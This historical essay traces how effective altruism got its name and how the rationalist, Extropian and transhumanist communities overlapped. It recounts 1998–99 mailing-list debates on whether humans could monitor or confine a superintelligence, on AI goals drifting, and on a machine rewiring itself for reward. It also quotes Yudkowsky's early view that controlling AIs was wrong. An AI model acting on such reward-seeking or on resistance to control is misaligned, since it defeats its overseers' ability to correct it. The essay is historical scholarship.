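Effective altruism got its name because two small projects in Oxford wanted to hire paid staff. Giving What We Can had been growing since its public launch in November 2009, and 80,000 Hours had started quietly in February 2011. To make hiring possible, their directors decided around August 2011 to register an umbrella charity, with the working title High Impact Alliance. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill (2014) used old emails to reconstruct what happened next.

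The directors also needed a word for the people involved. Most of the terms in use referred only to charity, and people who tried to do good effectively with their whole lives were usually called, jokingly, "super-hardcore do-gooders". On 13 October MacAskill complained to colleagues that "do-gooder" was the current term, "and it sucks". The group then brainstormed by combining words like "efficient" and "rational" with words like "benevolence" and "charity". In November the directors agreed to settle both names by vote.

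The shortlist of 5 December had fifteen entries, including Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community and Big Visions Network. Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. Michelle Hutchinson, soon to be one of the first employees, had preferred "rational altruism", and people from the American group Leverage Research had preferred "strategic altruism", but MacAskill recalls that nobody felt strongly about it.

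MacAskill writes that the founders meant the Centre "not to have a public presence at all" and to exist only as a legal entity, so hardly anyone outside was supposed to hear the name. He thought effective altruism was too abstract an idea to catch on. On 12 March 2012, three months after the vote, Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and early member, listed eight possible names for what he called a "young movement" in *A Name for a Movement?* (Kaufman, 2012). The list included "Effective Altruism", but he leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". He added a note on 28 February 2013 that the community seemed to have standardised on "Effective Altruism". Wikipedia's article on the subject appeared ten days later, according to *Timeline of effective altruism* on the Timelines wiki.

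MacAskill gives much of the credit for establishing the term to a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, which went online in May 2013. Judging by Kaufman's note, the name had largely prevailed by then. Either way, seventeen people chose the name for a charity in December 2011, and the movement took more than a year to adopt it.

### Earlier uses of the phrase

The term "effective altruism" is older than the vote. A comment under MacAskill's history points to a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" that a contributor called Anand wrote in January 2003 on the SL4 mailing list's wiki. The surviving copy includes edits up to October of that year.

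Anand argued that any sum of money, from $100 to $100 million, can do more or less to improve the human condition. Anand considered giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation a good deed, and more altruistic than spending it on presents for a loved one, but argued that a donor who learns of a way to do much greater and longer-lasting good should choose that, even if it is less emotionally satisfying. Anand's best-known examples were kinds of work on the singularity, which the page calls "the most effectively altruistic forms of work that one can presently do".

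Anand compared what the same money could achieve in different places and discounted how each gift feels, a method an effective altruist of 2013 would have recognised. The conclusion was close to the Singularity Institute's own appeal to donors. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023), a critical working paper, quotes the institute asking in 2002, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" However, Anand was recommending work to bring about the singularity, and the surviving text does not mention extinction. The text is good evidence that someone on SL4 reasoned like an effective altruist in 2003, but it gives no indication that this person worried about AI risk.

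Yudkowsky used a similar phrase in May 2007 in *Scope Insensitivity*, a post on Overcoming Bias. The post describes an experiment in which three groups of people said what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who wants to be "an effective altruist" has to think with the part of the brain that processes the zeroes, as well as the part that gets upset about one struggling bird.

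One reader of MacAskill's history took Yudkowsky's earlier use of the term as proof that it did not originate in Oxford. Yudkowsky replied that he was proud to have used it once, but that crediting him with coining it "might be giving me too much credit". He wrote that there are only so many things to call the idea, and that the Oxford group had chosen the phrase by a more careful process. It would have surprised him more to learn that Toby Ord remembered the line than that Ord had forgotten it. Still, he called his earlier use "not-quite-coincidental".

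The phrase "effective altruist" plausibly arose more than once by chance. Before the vote, one organiser sorted the suggestions into nine words for a person who does good and nine for how they do it, and "effective altruist" was one of the 81 possible pairs. Nine of the fifteen names on the shortlist contained "altruist" or "altruism". The SL4 page also mentions "EffectiveSelfishness", so its contributors were already putting "effective" in front of other nouns. Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, remembers proposing a field of "effective altruistic studies" on Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians.

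The phrase could have reached the Centre through LessWrong. The same reader pointed out that many people there, Ord among them, had read the site, to which Yudkowsky had moved his old posts. A post titled "New website on careers for optimal philanthropy", dated 22 November 2011, thirteen days before the vote, links to *Scope Insensitivity*, so somebody announcing a project very like 80,000 Hours evidently knew Yudkowsky's post. But the brainstorming had probably begun by then, and no published email shows a voter citing the line. Chance, perhaps helped by half-remembered reading, is the better explanation.

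Who was reading and arguing with whom before 2011 is better evidence of whether a community already existed than the origin of the phrase is, since people can pass on an idea without its name.

### The strands that merged

Anthis describes effective altruism as the convergence, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four overlapping communities. These were the Singularity Institute and LessWrong; GiveWell and its main funders; Felicifia; and the Oxford pair, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. GiveWell is an American charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Anthis hesitates to call anyone a founder of the movement because dozens of people were working on it full-time before 2012.

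These communities started from different questions. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had worked in finance and could not find good data on what charities achieved. Ord wanted to know how much one person could do by giving. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he calculated that a particular charity could cure someone of blindness for about £24. If he lived modestly on a professor's salary, he could give roughly £1 million over his lifetime, enough for about 42,000 cures. In its first year, 64 people joined Giving What We Can and pledged $21 million. The pledge was to fight poverty in developing countries, so a gift to the Singularity Institute would not have counted towards it.

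The same people were nevertheless active in more than one strand. Anthis lists Ord and MacAskill among the users of Felicifia, along with Carl Shulman, who also wrote about the risks of AI. Gleiberman (2023) notes in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* that Ord was collaborating with Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he first proposed Giving What We Can in 2007. Bostrom helped make the organisation's first logo. In December 2010, LessWrong held a contest for the best explanation of efficient charity, a year before the vote on a name for effective altruism.

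GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) shows what two of the strands shared and where they differed. Readers had asked whether they should give to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky knew the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. He found that many people in this community thought hard about how to do as much good as possible, and wrote that "their values overlap strongly with ours". He also believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor.

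Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student who later took part in the vote, challenged Karnofsky in the comments. He compared work on preventing human extinction to voting. A vote in a swing state may have about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but it can be worth casting. An effort with the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1% would reduce that risk by 1 in a billion on average. Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly do that much.

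Karnofsky answered that he had no objection to small probabilities. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no such figure for the Singularity Institute. He had only a story, which he found uncompelling, and he suspected that his brain could not assign it a low enough probability. In January 2012, a month after the vote in Oxford, he said that he still held the views in his original post. So the two men were already having a recognisably effective-altruist argument in 2010, though they had no shared name for it and disagreed about AI.

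The Centre for Effective Altruism described the movement as having grown mainly out of Giving What We Can. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become head of the Singularity Institute in 2011, objected. He asked whether LessWrong and GiveWell had not been large and important parts of the community before Giving What We Can existed. Nobody called it effective altruism at the time, he wrote, but "it was largely the same ideas and people".

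He was right about GiveWell's dates, but LessWrong opened only about eight months before Giving What We Can launched publicly, and Ord had suggested his project in 2007. The groups did have people in common, but "largely the same ideas" is too strong, at least for AI, since GiveWell and the Singularity Institute disagreed about the cause the institute existed to promote. Both sides also had an interest in the answer, because each was describing its own organisation's place in a successful movement.

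In early 2012, an observer could still describe the movement without mentioning AI. Kaufman's post listed six members of the unnamed movement, including GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and all six were concerned with giving, aid or careers. He left out LessWrong and the Singularity Institute. Gleiberman quotes MacAskill writing that same year that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that arguments about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, often convinced them later. In a 2014 survey of 813 people who considered themselves effective altruists, 71% supported work on global poverty and 54% supported work on at least one of AI risk, other existential risks and the far future.

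### When the rationalist community began

The rationalists never held a vote, so their starting date depends even more on what one looks for. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky often expressed annoyance and disappointment at how other members of the SL4 list reasoned in the early 2000s. His complaints are a sign of the interest that later held the community together, but one person's interest did not make a community. By late 2006, when Overcoming Bias began, people were studying bias together.

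Sources give either February or March 2009 for the opening of LessWrong, and both are correct. *Timeline of the rationality community* shows that Yudkowsky started the site in February, when visitors could register and comment but only administrators could post. He opened posting to other members on 5 March. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* adds that some of the first users came from the SL4 list. The rationalist forum therefore drew members directly from a transhumanist forum of 2000, though this does not show how many.

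The label is harder to date, because "rationalist" was already an old word for anyone who relies on reason. LessWrong described itself as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality", a phrase quoted in the EA Forum's account of the site's founding. Since that description refers to a community with a shared purpose, 2009 is a reasonable date for the label too.

| | Shared practice | Organised forum or group | Label |
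|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalist community | November 2006, with Overcoming Bias | February to March 2009, with LessWrong | About 2009 |
| Effective altruism | 2007, with GiveWell's research on charities | 2008 to 2009, with Felicifia and Giving What We Can | December 2011 for the charity, early 2013 for the movement |

The three dates for the rationalists span less than three years, while those for effective altruism span about six. A historian who starts when each group got its name will therefore leave out much more of the early history of effective altruism than of LessWrong.

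### The argument from the name's date

A quick argument for excluding Bostrom's early papers from the network is that the name dates from 2011, so nothing earlier belongs. The full argument has three premises.

1. Effective altruism got its name in December 2011.
2. A group does not exist until it has a name.
3. Nothing can belong to a group before the group exists.

The date is correct for the Centre for Effective Altruism, but it is almost nine years too late for the phrase and more than a year too early for the accepted name of a movement. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why naming a legal entity that its founders planned to keep out of sight should mark the beginning of a movement.

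A group can exist before it has a name, as the vote itself shows. In an October 2011 email, MacAskill complained that the lack of a good name was an obstacle for the community, which must already have existed. Requiring a name would also exclude Giving What We Can in 2009 and 80,000 Hours in early 2011, the two projects the Centre was set up to house. Similarly, the painters now known as Impressionists had worked and argued together for years before a hostile critic supplied the word in 1874.

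Effective altruists could have learned the idea from a philosopher who wrote about superintelligence in 1998, even though nobody could have belonged to their movement before it existed.

Even if all three premises were true, they would establish only when the effective-altruist half of the network began. The rationalists had been gathering at LessWrong since 2009, and the name that seventeen people chose for an Oxford charity doesn't affect when the rationalist community began.

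The failure of this argument does not show that everything earlier belongs. Giving What We Can in 2010 is easy to include, because its members had made the same pledge for the same reason, and several of its organisers later took part in the vote. A transhumanist mailing list in 1998 is much harder to include. Its members were in regular contact, but many had joined to discuss living longer, enhancing themselves or limiting government. Calling the list effective-altruist would make the mistake Skinner warned against, because it would credit its members with the aim of doing the most good for others, which most of them did not have.

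The same problem arises with individuals. *Gordon Irlam an effective altruist ahead of his time*, a post on the movement's forum, applies the label retroactively to a donor whose foundation made grants from 2000 to 2019. The largest share, 39%, went to the educational arm of RESULTS, an anti-poverty campaign. The foundation also gave $120,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute and $55,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This pattern of giving fits the label well, but it took two decades to form. The Future of Humanity Institute did not open until 2005, so the grant to it cannot show what Irlam believed in 2000.

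Anand is a better candidate for an effective altruist before the name existed, because the SL4 page records both Anand's choice of cause and the reasons for it, which date from 2003. But the page gives only one contributor's reasoning. Anand writes as if to persuade readers who might prefer the AIDS foundation, and the page doesn't show how many of the list's subscribers agreed.

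## Were the Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association part of the network?

Before Yudkowsky set up SL4, he spent several years on an older mailing list run by the Extropy Institute in California. The institute grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that the British philosopher Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. The title was a new word for the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) dates the institute to 1992, while *The Subculture*, an account of the early Extropians, gives 1990 and puts their number at a couple of hundred at most.

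More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, described the attitudes that people who called themselves Extropians shared "to various degrees". He listed five principles:

- **Boundless expansion:** seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and room to spread into space.
- **Self-transformation:** improving one's own mind, character and body.
- **Dynamic optimism:** expecting good results and working to bring them about.
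- **Intelligent technology:** using science to overcome the limits of human biology.
- **Spontaneous order:** preferring free markets and voluntary cooperation to central planning.

The Extropians' politics were strongly libertarian. More wrote that society was evolving away from feudalism, authoritarianism and democracy, towards "a polycentric system of distributed power". His reading list included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for replacing the state with markets. It also included Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology and Hans Moravec's on robots.

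Max More showed little worry about AI. He listed it among the technologies that would improve lives, and he expected people to eventually merge with their machines. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but refused to let caution hold back progress, and he accused some environmentalists of hallucinating catastrophe. Anyone who warned the list about human extinction would have been arguing against its prevailing mood.

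Other parts of the document would have fit in on LessWrong in 2009. More wanted Extropians to examine their own beliefs critically, take pride in learning from error, and study decision theory and game theory. Many sceptics' and humanists' societies also prize reason, so this resemblance matters mainly because the same people later turned up in both communities.

Hanson joined the Extropians' mailing list when it began, and Bostrom joined in 1995. Sandberg, then a student, was a regular, and Yudkowsky started posting as a teenager. Other participants included the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the programmer Hal Finney, who wrote about electronic cash in a 1993 issue of Extropy Institute's *Extropy*. Bostrom recalls that some regulars simply liked discussing the future and were not "joiners".

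The list also drew people whose main interests lay elsewhere. Chislenko (1996), in *CONF/ORG*, asked the cypherpunks, who promoted encryption to defend privacy, to help find a date for the third Extropian conference that wouldn't clash with any event of "extropian/transhumanist/libertarian/life-extension/cypherpunk interest". Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, and the investor Peter Thiel, who gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in 2006, both posted to the list.

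### What survives of the list

The list was private for its first five years. In *History/archive of list*, Freeman (1996) explained that nobody could forward a message without its writer's permission, which gave people some confidence that their views would not reach their employers. Publishing the old messages would have required permission from "a ton of people", and Freeman thought that anything of value in them was "essentially lost".

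On 3 August 1996, the day after Freeman's message, More confirmed that there was no public archive of the first five years and that the current one had started a couple of weeks earlier. In a second message that evening, More wrote that the list "has always been private, but now it's not". Some later accounts describe everything before 1998 as private, which dates the change about a year and a half too late. Wei Dai, one of the original participants, put a mirror of the archive online that includes messages from 1996 and 1997.

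The early messages survived. Max More had nearly all of them on floppy disks, and Robin Hanson had many megabytes of his own. Hanson suggested that a volunteer collect everyone's copies and permissions, then run a program to delete the words of anyone who had not agreed. Three years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought nobody had kept the messages, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. "Eliezer, relax!" More replied, adding that he had practically all of them and believed at least a couple of other people did too. But the public archives still start in 1996.

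The public part of the Extropians' discussions is large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on LessWrong, introduces a searchable copy of about 130,000 messages that some 2,000 people wrote over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. Including the list that replaced it, the total is 256,000.

The missing years cover Hanson's first five years on the list and roughly the first year of Bostrom's membership. An argument that looks original in a 1997 post may repeat one from 1993 that only a few people can check. Historians can use the archive to show that two people had discussed the dangers of AI by a certain date, but not to rule out that they had done so before July 1996.

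The subject may already have been familiar by then. Tabarrok reports in *A double feature on the Extropians* being "constantly surprised", while reading through the archive, by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk was there in 1996. The archive covers less than six months of that year, so people had probably been discussing some of those arguments for years.

### The September 1998 debate about the singularity

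In the summer of 1998 Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's 1993 essay. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) reports that he invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each and that 13 did so. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists all the invitees, who included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good, but none of these three contributed. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

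Vinge expected the first minds smarter than humans to quickly build still smarter ones, perhaps transforming the world within a month or two. He also thought nobody could know what would happen after that. Most of the commentators disputed at least one of these claims.

| Participant | Main argument |
|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Designers make the easiest improvements first, so a smarter mind may find further progress harder. People can also understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. |
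| Max More | A superintelligence would still need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, so change would be fast but not sudden. |
| Anders Sandberg | Competing groups and earlier prototypes would probably stop any single owner of the technology from dominating everyone else. |
| Michael Nielsen, a physicist | Very intelligent machines might have no wish to dominate people, and the laws of physics and computation would limit them. |
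| Nick Bostrom | A superintelligence would act on the values its makers gave it, so people could predict some of what it would do. |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | The singularity was inevitable, would happen very fast and would be good, even if humanity did not survive it. |
| Vernor Vinge, in reply | The change would probably be very fast, but a slow one would be much safer. |

Bostrom came close to a central argument for AI risk, describing how a catastrophe could happen without suggesting that it was likely. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent being would not necessarily reject its original goals for a worthier one. A superintelligence's only goal might be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. But Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one like that, and he thought that only a serious mistake by its makers would give a superintelligence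 values they had not intended.

Yudkowsky warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He argued that he could not work out the ultimate good, so the best he could do was help to create minds that could. If those minds exterminated people, he thought, their reasons would be so compelling that any human raised to their level would agree. He did list ways in which a civilisation might destroy itself before reaching the singularity, and he included attempts to control AIs ("imposing arbitrary coercions on AIs") alongside nuclear war and runaway nanotechnology.

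Vinge worried about extinction more openly than most of the others. He wrote that his version of the singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity. He imagined two countries with military programmes for superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win everything, and both taking enormous risks in the last hours of the race. He admitted that Yudkowsky's comment moved him, but he was wary of how it presented the singularity as both good and inevitable, a combination he associated with many of the most successful ideologies.

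Four of the people in the debate, Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, later wrote for Overcoming Bias. In 1998 they were already reading one another's work on superintelligence, and Hanson's doubts about rapid self-improvement resembled those he would put to Yudkowsky ten years later. They did not yet agree that AI was dangerous. They were all responding to Vinge, so any worry they shared could have come from him.

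### Bostrom and Yudkowsky in December 1998

Bostrom and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on the list that December. Yudkowsky believed that if morality was objective, superintelligent beings would discover it and act on it, so people could safely leave moral decisions to them. Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise right and wrong, but might not be motivated to do what was right. He therefore wanted its makers to give it strong moral drives and a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

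Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" on 6 December. He asked what would happen if the makers chose the wrong values, or if two values conflicted. An AI with a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to change themselves or even relieve their boredom. Small errors in the original design could also grow as the AI rewrote itself. He wanted to program it to look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set, and he put the chance that coercing an AI would save people from extermination at about 1%. He also thought it immoral to make sure that a superintelligence would be kind to humans.

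Bostrom (1998) answered the next day. He thought a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good", so its makers would not have to foresee every case, but they would have to define a moral system that valued human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. If they got it wrong, he wrote, "then possibly we're fucked". He considered Yudkowsky's nightmare unlikely, however, and thought safeguards could make it less likely still. For example, the makers could let humans and their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision.

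Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard early and getting into the driver's seat. In an argument designed for someone with Yudkowsky's views, he also said that even a person who doubted the worth of human life should protect it as "a wise moral insurance policy", because it might turn out to have great moral value. He hoped to write a paper over Christmas on controlling a superintelligence.

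The argument continued in February 1999. Bostrom now suggested that people could keep a roughly human-level AI safe by confining it or watching it closely, and that only far more intelligent, malicious minds would be dangerous. Yudkowsky objected that an AI's goals would have to survive the change from one stage to the next. He argued that humans could not monitor that change, because they would understand an AI's self-designed program about as well as a blind man could understand a painting by examining one pixel at a time.

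Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI's goals would last. Bostrom thought that a rational being would not deliberately change its most fundamental values. Yudkowsky replied that people do so whenever they change religion. His own had gone from survival to serving humanity, then to bringing about the singularity, and finally to doing what was right. He expected only the last to remain stable in an AI. He did agree that selfish, badly programmed machines must not wipe out humanity, because there was some probability that human beings "had intrinsic moral value and should have been preserved".

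These messages show that Bostrom did not learn to worry about AI from Yudkowsky. Bostrom had already treated intelligence and good values as separate in his comment on Vinge that summer, and Yudkowsky spent the winter arguing against him. They do not show where Bostrom got the idea. He could have worked it out himself, or met it in earlier reading or in the private messages of 1995 and 1996.

Influence in the other direction, from Bostrom to Yudkowsky, is likely but not proven. Less than three months after Bostrom made the insurance argument, Yudkowsky gave a very similar reason for preserving humanity, and his first work on Friendly AI followed the same reasoning. But he already took moral uncertainty seriously, so he may have thought of the argument on his own.

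Each of them also had a part of the argument that the other lacked. Bostrom saw that great intelligence did not guarantee good values, but he was fairly relaxed about specifying those values. Yudkowsky saw how badly specifying them could go wrong, and concluded that people should not attempt it. The later case for AI risk uses both points. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not independent sources for it, because they had spent several months reading and answering each other's part of the argument.

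The participants are unsure who invented one of the best-known examples, the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because it has no other goal. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report on an online reunion, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented it. Bostrom made it famous, and his 1998 park-bench example was an early version of the same idea.

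### The Extropians under the four rules

Defining the network by what its members called themselves excludes the Extropians, who proudly used their own name and did not call themselves effective altruists or, in the later sense, rationalists.

The institutional boundary also excludes them, at least in the 1990s, because the network had no organisations to which anyone could have a formal tie. A historian could call the Extropy Institute the network's first organisation, but that would assume the Extropians were part of the network. After July 2000, an Extropian who worked for the Singularity Institute or gave it money would fall inside the boundary, but the rest of the list would remain outside.

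The conversation boundary includes the Extropians by definition, since it starts with their list in 1991. The debates of 1998 are a good reason to accept that date, because future leaders of the rationalist community were exchanging arguments about superintelligence eight years before Overcoming Bias began. GiveWell and Giving What We Can both began with questions about charity, so the connection with effective altruism is much weaker, and 1991 is a less suitable starting date for that part of the network.

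It also includes too many people. At least four of the thirteen commentators on Vinge later wrote for Overcoming Bias, but Hanson had chosen the invitees for their interest in the subject. The proportion among the archive's 2,000 authors was almost certainly far smaller, though nobody has traced them all, and many had come to discuss cryonics, politics or life on Mars. It makes more sense to include the people who exchanged arguments about AI than everyone who subscribed.

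A boundary based on shared ideas includes the Extropians, because they were transhumanists and often talked about the singularity. But it also groups More with Yudkowsky, though they have drawn opposite conclusions from many of the same ideas. At the reunion in January 2026, More stressed the danger of failing to build advanced AI, which might save people from dying of old age. Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and former president of the Extropy Institute, said that they had all known one another for decades and were "not aligned". Mindplex's writer openly sides against Yudkowsky and may have made the two men's views seem further apart, but More's position fits what he wrote in 1996 and 1998.

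More had about as much contact with the network as anyone could have. He ran the institute behind the list, read its messages for years and debated superintelligence with the people who became most worried about it, but he was still unconvinced by the argument for AI risk. His case shows that being part of the conversation made the argument easy to encounter but did not guarantee that people would accept it. How many Extropians accepted it is unknown, though a researcher could now use the public archive to make a reasonable estimate for the years after July 1996.

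### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom introduced the association to the Extropians list on 2 February 1998. He co-founded it with Pearce, a British utilitarian philosopher. In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". It would hold conferences, publish the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and inform the public about the benefits of new technologies "but also the risks". Membership was free, and Bostrom asked people on the list to help with the website and design a logo.

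In his 2005 history, Bostrom wrote that he and Pearce wanted a more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in its earlier gatherings. They also wanted an organisation for transhumanists of every political persuasion. As a founder, he had an interest in presenting the association as the respectable one, but his 1998 announcement confirms at least the academic ambition.

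The association began with two main documents, a short declaration of principles and the much longer *Transhumanist FAQ*. People on the Extropians list helped write the FAQ. In July 1998 Bostrom posted an outline (*FAQ*, 1998) that included questions on dangers and superintelligence, both of which Nielsen had suggested. Bostrom assumed that anything posted in the discussion would become common property, for all participants to copy and use, so it is very hard to say who contributed which idea.

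The following month Bostrom posted a draft answer on superintelligence. He defined it by ability alone and left open how it would work and whether it would be conscious. In February 1999 he announced the finished document in *The FAQ is completed!* (Bostrom, 1999), giving its length as more than 15,000 words and thanking at least 50 contributors. He singled out Sandberg and Kathryn Aegis, an American feminist and disability rights activist. Max More also supplied material, and the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, lists Yudkowsky among the FAQ's contributors on its website. Yudkowsky's February argument with Bostrom about AI goals had grown out of a discussion of additions to the FAQ.

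The association's literature discussed dangers from the beginning. In *What is Transhumanism?*, an essay of the same period, Bostrom (1998) described possible futures ranging from lasting bliss to the extinction of intelligent life. In 2003 the association published Bostrom's second version of *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which warned that "even the survival of our species could be at risk" and called preventing disasters an essential part of the transhumanist agenda. Bostrom (2003) included uncontrolled AI among the risks, along with biological warfare and the misuse of nanotechnology. Yet the FAQ mainly explained and defended transhumanism, and superintelligence was one of its many subjects.

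Most of the association's public arguments were about human enhancement. In 2005 Bostrom described the transhumanist agenda as making enhancement "safely available to all persons", and he stressed that transhumanism did not depend on superintelligence being possible. Genetic screening, drugs that improve memory or mood, and treatments for ageing were already here or only a few decades away. Opponents also concentrated on biology, so someone could have followed the dispute without thinking about dangerous AI. Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's Council on Bioethics, feared that technology would strip birth, work and death of their meaning. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist on the council, thought that altering human nature would undermine equal rights. The bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues proposed making inheritable genetic changes a crime against humanity.

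The journal did publish work on AI, including a paper in which Hanson asked whether a singularity was just around the corner. He had already drawn on that paper in his comment on Vinge, so the journal's readers and the list's subscribers got some of the same arguments.

### The quarrel over politics

The association's political differences with the Extropians were more about who would benefit from technology than about AI. The Extropians favored personal freedom and unregulated markets. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes, who helped run the association, proposed a "democratic transhumanism" in which the state would regulate new technologies for safety and ensure that everyone could get them, including people without money or technical knowledge. Like the Extropians, he supported each person's right to control their own body.

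By then More had replaced "spontaneous order" in his principles with "open society", which still opposed authoritarian control but committed Extropians less firmly to the free market. The two organisations continued to share people despite the quarrel. Sandberg and More had contributed to the association's founding FAQ, and the association's members held a wide range of political views.

The quarrel has some bearing on AI risk, because people who accept safety regulation for drugs and genes may find it easier to accept for AI. But Hughes's case for regulation did not depend on any danger from superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued about that danger on the Extropians list without appealing to government. Political disagreement with the Extropians is therefore weak evidence that someone came to AI risk independently.

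### The association under the four rules

The association is outside the network under the name boundary because, like the Extropians, it was older than both labels and used a different one. It was also outside under the institutional boundary when it began, since the Singularity Institute was founded two years later. Bostrom's later positions can give him formal ties to the network, but they cannot change the status of the association he founded in 1998.

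Under the conversation boundary, the answer depends on the year. In 1998 and early 1999 the association was plainly inside the network. Bostrom announced it on the Extropians list, looked for volunteers there and wrote the FAQ with help from people on the list. By 2004 the association had attracted people who cared mostly about genetics, disability or equal access to medicine, and many of them may never have exchanged a message with Hanson or Yudkowsky. Someone who joined that year could have come to believe in AI risk with little or no influence from the old list, though the FAQ would have been an obvious place to encounter the idea.

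The idea boundary includes the association more clearly than any other organization, since transhumanism is in its name. This boundary helps to find people who might have learned about AI risk from the association's publications. It is less useful for deciding who belonged to a community, because it would include a member who wanted better treatments for ageing even if they had never heard of the singularity.

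The case for including the association depends mainly on its founders and its first year. The same few people wrote for the list, the FAQ and the journal, and they mentioned extinction and uncontrolled AI there well before the rationalist blogs existed. But members could join, campaign and leave without taking any interest in AI, which is a reason against including the association as a whole. A historian studying influence should include the FAQ and the people who argued over it, and look separately for evidence about everyone else.

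## Were Bostrom's early papers written inside the network?

While Bostrom was arguing with the Extropians on their mailing list, he was building an academic career in philosophy. Between 1997 and 2003 he wrote five papers that bear on AI risk. He addressed most of them to academic readers, but he had tried out much of the material on people he knew from the list.

### The papers of 1997 and 1998

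In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) proposed a new kind of philosophy that would aim to predict the future. He wrote the first version, subtitled "How philosophers could make themselves useful", at the London School of Economics in April 1997, and *Coloquia Manilana* published the paper in 2000. He thought that some of the most important questions about technology fell between the sciences, and that a philosopher who learned enough science could help answer them.

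Superintelligence was one of his examples. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that someone would create it within 40 years. He listed questions for philosophers to work on, such as whether its makers could program it to be philanthropic, and whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions against manipulation.

Bostrom worked through one problem in more detail. If people reward a machine with pleasure whenever it solves a physics problem, and the machine can rewire itself, it will realise that switching on the pleasure directly is easier and lose interest in the physics. His answer was to give the machine a goal in the outside world. A machine that wants the problem solved gains nothing by making itself feel pleased or falsely believe that it has succeeded.

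This explains why a superintelligence might be useless, but not why it might be lethal. The threats to survival Bostrom described in the paper came mainly from nanotechnology, which means building devices atom by atom and could produce self-replicating machines that destroy all life. In a note, he allowed that replacing humanity with "something arguably superior" might not count as doomsday.

The following year, Bostrom (1998) set out a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033. The paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, appeared in the *International Journal of Futures Studies* and is mostly about hardware and neuroscience. Bostrom estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with about 5,000 connections that carry 100 signals a second, and that each signal contains about five bits. Multiplying these gives 250,000 trillion operations a second, which he rounded to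 100,000 trillion. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a much lower figure, 100 trillion, by comparing the human retina with computer programs that do a similar job.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. Reaching Moravec's figure would take about six doublings of speed, and reaching Bostrom's about sixteen. Bostrom calculated that if speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns by about 2012. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, through the self-improvement that Good had described.

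Bostrom discussed danger in one paragraph near the end. He wrote that people might see superintelligence as a threat to the survival of the species, and that experts disagreed about whether programmers could guarantee its obedience. He predicted that people would probably build it even without such a guarantee, because of profit, curiosity and military competition. He did not say how likely a catastrophe was or recommend doing anything about it.

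### "Existential Risks"

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, made human extinction the main subject. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four groups:

- **Bangs:** sudden extinction, by accident or by design.
- **Crunches:** humanity survives but never reaches a "posthuman" stage, in which people have far greater abilities and much longer lives.
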